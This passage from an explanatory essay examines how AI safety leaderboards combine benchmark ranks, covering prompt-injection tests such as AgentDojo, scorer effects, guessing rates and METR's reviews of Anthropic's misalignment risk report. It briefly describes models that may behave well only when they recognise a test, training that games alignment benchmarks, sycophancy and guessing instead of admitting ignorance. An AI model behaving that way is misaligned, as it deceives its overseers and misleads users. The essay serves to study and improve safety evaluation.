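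These are the ranks and products for five of the 11 models, with tied models sharing the midpoint of their places:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Rank product | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 155 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 165 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 220 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1,331 | 7 |
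| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 2,200 | 11 |

Any of the top three systems can rank first when one test is removed. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first without AgentHarm, and GPT-5.4 ranks first without AgentDojo. Qwen 3.5 Plus stays first when either InjecAgent or ODCV-Bench is removed.

Grok 4.20 ranks last on three of the four tests and first on AgentDojo. Its harmful-task score on AgentHarm is 74%, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rank product still places Grok seventh and Gemini last, because multiplying ranks can strongly reward a single first place. Adding the ranks puts Grok last, with a total of 34 to Gemini's 29.5.

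The AgentDojo results need checking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack in InjecAgent but none in AgentDojo, although both tests involve hidden instructions. Li and colleagues think the weakness is real because the models rank similarly in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a setup error that affected all the workplaces would produce the same consistency. Until someone repeats the test independently, it is risky to let the order of Qwen and GPT-5.4 depend on this one column.

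The twelfth model, Llama 4 Maverick, has no AgentHarm result because of technical access limits. If it had come last of the four on that test, adding it would put Claude (242) ahead of GPT-5.4 (272) and leave Qwen first (175). If it had come first on AgentHarm, it would rank first overall (168), despite having the worst result on InjecAgent.

### How far results from small models carry over

The numbers from small open models shouldn't be applied directly to frontier systems, but some of the problems carry over. Ambiguous answers are probably the least serious of them, because Shaik and colleagues found a much lower share of ambiguous labels in published AirBench results for models with 7 billion parameters or more. A frontier model is therefore unlikely to rank below an incoherent one.

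The effect of the scorer does carry over to safety benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks. Scoring refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions, which also required a different scorer, raised measured safety by 4.8 points on BBQ and 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

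A change that affects all models equally would leave the ranking alone, but some changes affect models in opposite ways. Gringras also ran the models inside a program that splits a task into parts, has the model work on each part separately and combines the results. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The gap between them therefore shifted by 35.6 points because of the software around the models. (Gringras had used Claude Opus 4.6 to build the test software, and recommends that an independent team repeat the study with another model.)

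Gringras also estimated how reliably an average of the four benchmarks distinguishes the models, and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this study as evidence that safety results hardly carry over from one benchmark to another. The interval in the October 2026 version is too wide to support such a firm conclusion, because it includes both useless and very good reliability. The study does show that six models and four benchmarks are too few to justify relying on one combined score.

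The stability that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found at the top and bottom of their ranking may not hold in other rankings. Their bottom models had lost their ability to refuse, which any scorer would detect. A ranking of frontier systems usually has no such outliers, so all of it may be as unstable as the middle of theirs. Their benchmarks also all tested how models respond to harmful requests. When benchmarks test different kinds of behavior, even an extreme result can reverse, as it did for Grok 4.20.

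Frontier models also saturate older tests. Li and colleagues used a harder setting of InjecAgent after most models had near-zero failure rates on the standard one. Ten of the 11 models with complete results still had no failures on the harder setting, and the eleventh failed one case in 50, so these results contribute almost nothing to the order of the best systems.

### Knowledge and guessing on current models

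Some of the most capable current models also guess the most. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. At maximum effort, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

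AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model may say that it does not know. As Artificial Analysis explained when it introduced the test in 2025, a score that counts only correct answers encourages models to guess every time. The firm therefore publishes several metrics, and in a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, each of the three main ones had a different winner:

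| Metric | First place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index that penalizes wrong answers | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 44 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% |
| Guessing rate, lower is better | MiniCPM5-1B | 1% |

A tiny model has the best score on guessing. A system that declined every question would score even better, with a rate of 0%, so this metric has to be read alongside accuracy, just as refusal of harmful requests has to be read alongside over-refusal.

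The guessing rate is also hard to compare between models, because it covers only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and guesses on a fifth of the rest. Their guessing rates are 50% and 20%, but both give ten wrong answers per hundred questions. For a clinic, that count of wrong answers is more useful than the guessing rate.

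According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every developer made the same progress, ranks would not show it.

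## What a first place says about safety, and how to report it

If every system became more dangerous by the same amount, one of them would still come first. A first place for safety can show only that a system did better than the listed rivals on the listed metrics, and another rule for combining those metrics might have produced a different winner. Readers could also take "ranked first for safety" to mean that the system is the safest available or that it is safe enough to use, but ranks can't support either claim.

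### What ranks leave out

So far the invented systems have had ranks but no scores. Suppose they got these scores, in percent, which produce exactly the same ranks:

| Metric | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, jailbreak resistance | 98 | 95 | 91 | 87 | 60 |
| M2, refusal of harmful requests | 99 | 97 | 92 | 95 | 82 |
| M3, compliance with harmless requests | 71 | 94 | 90 | 85 | 98 |
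| M4, honesty under pressure | 62 | 88 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| M5, unbiased answers | 91 | 94 | 88 | 97 | 79 |
| M6, science knowledge | 91 | 83 | 87 | 70 | 77 |

Each test has 2,000 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the gaps.

A ranks first on jailbreak resistance, withstanding 98% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87. For B, the probability is 0.99, so A is better, but neither would reliably stop a patient attacker. A would also rank first if it withstood only 61% of attempts and every rival did worse.

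Real models can also rank first and still behave unsafely. In Stanford CRFM's 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best HarmBench score of nine models after the automated attack, but it scored only 0.879 out of 1. GPT-4o mini was second with 0.765, and the smaller Llama 3 model was third with 0.630. Stanford CRFM warns that HELM Safety is "not able to designate models as safe" because it doesn't cover every risk. It expects that even the best models will very likely still behave unsafely.

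A perfect score doesn't rule out failures either. If a system passes all n cases in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. A system that passes all 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests could therefore give harmful answers to up to about 3% of such requests. Rare failures do occur in practice, as when GPT-4 Turbo and the larger Llama 3 model refused every request in that test except one, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money.

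An evaluator would also need metrics for every harm that matters, and an agreed way to weigh them, to call a system the safest overall. A and B each lead on three metrics, so which one counts as safer depends on the weights.

### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

A already has the worst honesty score in the table, so if that score fell from 62% to zero, its rank product would still be 75 and it would still win. Its developer also gains nothing in the ranking by raising the score from 62% to 73%, because E, the next lowest, has 74%.

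It is sometimes reasonable to accept more failures of one kind for fewer of another. The total expected harm from a system is

harm = Σ (number of requests × failure rate × harm per failure)

with one term for each kind of failure. Suppose that in a year a clinic's patients press its system for a particular answer 100 times, and that people try to jailbreak it ten times. At the rates in the table, A would give 38 false answers and B 12, while A would let through 0.2 jailbreaks and B 0.5. Choosing A means 26 more false answers and 0.3 fewer jailbreaks, so it makes sense only if one jailbreak does as much harm as about 87 false answers. That could be true of a system with access to the clinic's records, but hardly of one that only answers questions.

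The rank product lets strengths offset weaknesses without using any of these numbers. It gives the same credit for moving from second to first on jailbreak resistance, which takes three percentage points in this table, as for moving from fourth to second on honesty, which takes 14. Nobody decided that three points of jailbreak resistance were worth 14 points of honesty. Equal weights contain value judgments like this one, even though they may look neutral, and the judgments change whenever the gaps between systems change.

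A trade-off that lowers total harm can still be unacceptable to the people it harms. A patient who gets false advice about a dose is not helped by the same system's refusal to explain how to build a bomb. This is the main reason to set minimum scores.

### For and against a single ranking

The strongest argument for a single ranking is that most people who choose an AI system cannot study dozens of test results. Stanford CRFM calls public reporting of standardized safety tests "vital for understanding the risks of language models". In 2024, developers mostly reported tests they had chosen, and outsiders could not always check independent results. The UK AI Safety Institute, for example, had published findings on five models without naming them. Using ranks also means the evaluator doesn't have to invent a common scale for dollars and percentages.

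A ranking also puts pressure on developers. Li and colleagues write in *Libra-Leaderboard* that leaderboards "play a significant role in steering" the development of language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. A published safety ranking could encourage such a race by making it obvious which developers have fallen behind.

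But the company that ranks first may still be doing too little. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's account and doubts that Anthropic is doing enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", and adds that a verdict on the company depends on what one thinks would be sufficient. Two people can therefore agree on every rank and still disagree about whether the winner is safe enough.

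Developers may also train their systems to do well on the listed tests without making them safer in use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is "hard to tell" whether training simply taught the models to game them. *Libra-Leaderboard* partly defends against this by drawing a new selection of safety datasets every quarter and releasing the questions from the previous round. This makes the answers harder to memorize, but a developer can still train for the general style of the tests.

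Much of the case for a single ranking only supports running the same tests on every system and publishing all the results, which an evaluator can do without combining ranks. But readers still need a summary, and if the evaluator doesn't provide one, a journalist or a marketing department will. A single ranking is therefore worth publishing as long as every system in it has met minimum scores and the individual results appear beside it.

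### A safety judgment that ranks cannot replace

Experts look at different evidence for the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as of July 15, 2026. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model acting against its developer's intentions) was low. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models probably could not misbehave unnoticed. Another is that the company would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misbehavior, partly because a model would need several attempts and monitoring would catch at least one.

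Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

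A benchmark rank contains none of the things on which this judgment rests:

- **Capability limits.** Safety tests seldom measure how much damage a system could do if it tried. A new version could keep its first place on every test and still be capable enough to make the old judgment wrong.
- **Safeguards.** Two companies could run the same model, one with strict limits on what it can access and one with none. A test of the model alone would give both the same rank.
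- **Monitoring.** The risk also depends on whether anyone would notice misbehavior in time to stop it, which is a fact about the company's staff and software.

Tests may not show how a model normally behaves. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could come first on every metric.

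Such judgments can use an absolute limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Every leading company's models could cross such a threshold in the same month without their order changing in any ranking.

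The quality of the evidence for a verdict also matters. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about internal use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and by other evidence from after the model's release, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

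Expert judgments are harder for outsiders to check than rankings. Anyone can recompute a rank product from published ranks, but Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which outsiders cannot read in full. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Even if the experts are right about catastrophic risk, a clinic still needs test results to judge whether a system gives good advice on medicines.

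### A reporting procedure

An evaluator who wants to publish a rank-product leaderboard can avoid most of these misunderstandings with the following procedure:

1. Before running any tests, publish the intended use, the metrics with their exact formulas, the metric families and the minimum scores, with a reason for each choice.
2. Exclude every system that misses a minimum.
3. Rank the remaining systems on each metric, take the geometric mean of the ranks within each family, and multiply the results across families.
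4. Publish every score and every single-metric rank, and include the scores of the excluded systems.
5. Repeat the calculation for every metric set that someone could reasonably defend, and publish how often each system wins.
6. List the systems that no rival matches or beats on every metric.
7. Put systems in the same group if their order changes from one check to another.

Contest organizers often leave out basic information about their rankings. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the study that resampled medical imaging contests, covered 549 tasks from 150 contests. Organizers gave a reason for their metrics in 23% of the tasks, explained how they computed ranks in 36%, and described how they handled uncertainty in 5%.

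The plan has to include the exact formula for each metric because a small change can reverse a result. In many of these contests, programs had to outline an organ or a tumor in a scan. One common metric, the Hausdorff distance, is based on the largest gap between the program's outline and the correct one. A variant ignores the largest 5% of gaps. In one contest, switching to the variant moved a program from last of ten to first.

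Minimum scores need a margin for measurement error. If a system passes a share p of n cases, the evaluator can require that

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

is at least the minimum. This is an approximate lower limit for the true share, with 95% confidence. D scored 83% on honesty over 2,000 cases, which gives a lower limit of 81.6%, so it would meet a minimum of 80%. With the same score on only 100 cases, the limit would be 76.8% and D would fail. Developers then have a reason to support larger tests.

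The list in step 6 uses no weights. It leaves out a system if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, because no sensible weighting could put the weaker system ahead. This also excludes near-copies that are slightly worse than their originals on every metric. But the list is often long. If the ranks were random, with five systems and six metrics, an average of 4.7 systems would be on it, because nearly every system would beat each rival on something. With 20 systems and three metrics, the average would be about seven, so the list is more useful when there are many systems and few metrics.

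### A sample report for the five systems

Suppose the evaluator wants to compare the invented systems for use as general office assistants. The plan, published in advance, has five safety metrics in four families, with M1 and M2 in the same family. Science knowledge appears beside the ranking but does not count toward it. The minimums are 85% for M1 and M5, 90% for M2, and 80% for M3 and M4.

A fails on compliance with harmless requests and on honesty. E fails on everything except compliance with harmless requests. The evaluator ranks the other three again:

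| System | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Rank product over families | Group | Science knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 14.7 | 2 | 87% |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 22.0 | 2 | 70% |

For example, C's geometric mean for the first family is √(2 × 3) = 2.45, so its rank product is 2.45 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 14.7.

The evaluator accepts six metric sets as defensible: M1, M2 or both, each with or without science knowledge, and always with M3, M4 and M5. B wins all six. It also wins all six if A and E go back into the ranking, so its first place does not depend on excluding them. (When M1 and M2 counted separately, A won one of these sets.)

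The order of C and D is less certain. Among the three systems that met the minimums, C is ahead of D in five sets and tied with it in one. When A and E are included in the ranking, C is ahead in four sets, D is ahead in one, and they tie in one. C and D therefore share the second group. All three systems are on the list from step 6, since C is the best of the three on honesty and D is the best on bias.

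The evaluator could publish this summary above the table:

> We tested five systems for use as office assistants. B, C and D met our minimum scores, but A and E did not. Of the three that passed, B ranked first under all six metric sets that we considered reasonable. C and D share second place because their order depends on details of the method. We did not test privacy, safety in long conversations, or the safeguards that a buyer might add.

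The clinic can reach a different decision from the same results by setting a minimum score for honesty. If the minimum is 90%, B fails and only C is left. If it is 95%, no system passes, and the clinic should buy none. A rank product alone cannot show that every system falls short, because it always puts at least one system first.

### Reasons to distrust such a report

Readers should be as suspicious of the minimums as of the metrics. The lower limit on honesty is 86.8% for B and 91.0% for C, so any minimum between those figures removes B and makes C the winner. Someone who wanted C to win could look at the scores, choose 90%, and give a respectable reason for it. Readers should therefore check that the evaluator set the minimums in a plan dated before the tests. The plan should also list the metric sets considered defensible, because an evaluator can make almost any winner look stable by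 accepting only the sets that favor it. The report should explain every later change to the plan.

Another bad sign would be if the evaluator hadn't checked whether the winner depends on which test cases were used. Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled the cases of 56 medical imaging tasks from 2015, and with the most common metric the winner was stable in only 21% of them. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could take first place if a single case was removed. Medical imaging tasks often have few cases (the median was 20), so the winner of a safety test with 2,000 should be much more stable, but the evaluator should still publish the result of the check.

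The sample report would also be much less convincing if one company's AI model had graded all the answers and a second grader produced a different order, or if a system had changed since the tests. The results apply only to the version and settings tested. An update that made B more willing to please its users could lower its honesty score, even if B kept the same name.

Finally, readers should know what influence the developers had. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good model. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. A safety leaderboard should likewise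 disclose who paid for the tests, which developers saw the results early, and whether any of them could withdraw a system after seeing a bad score.
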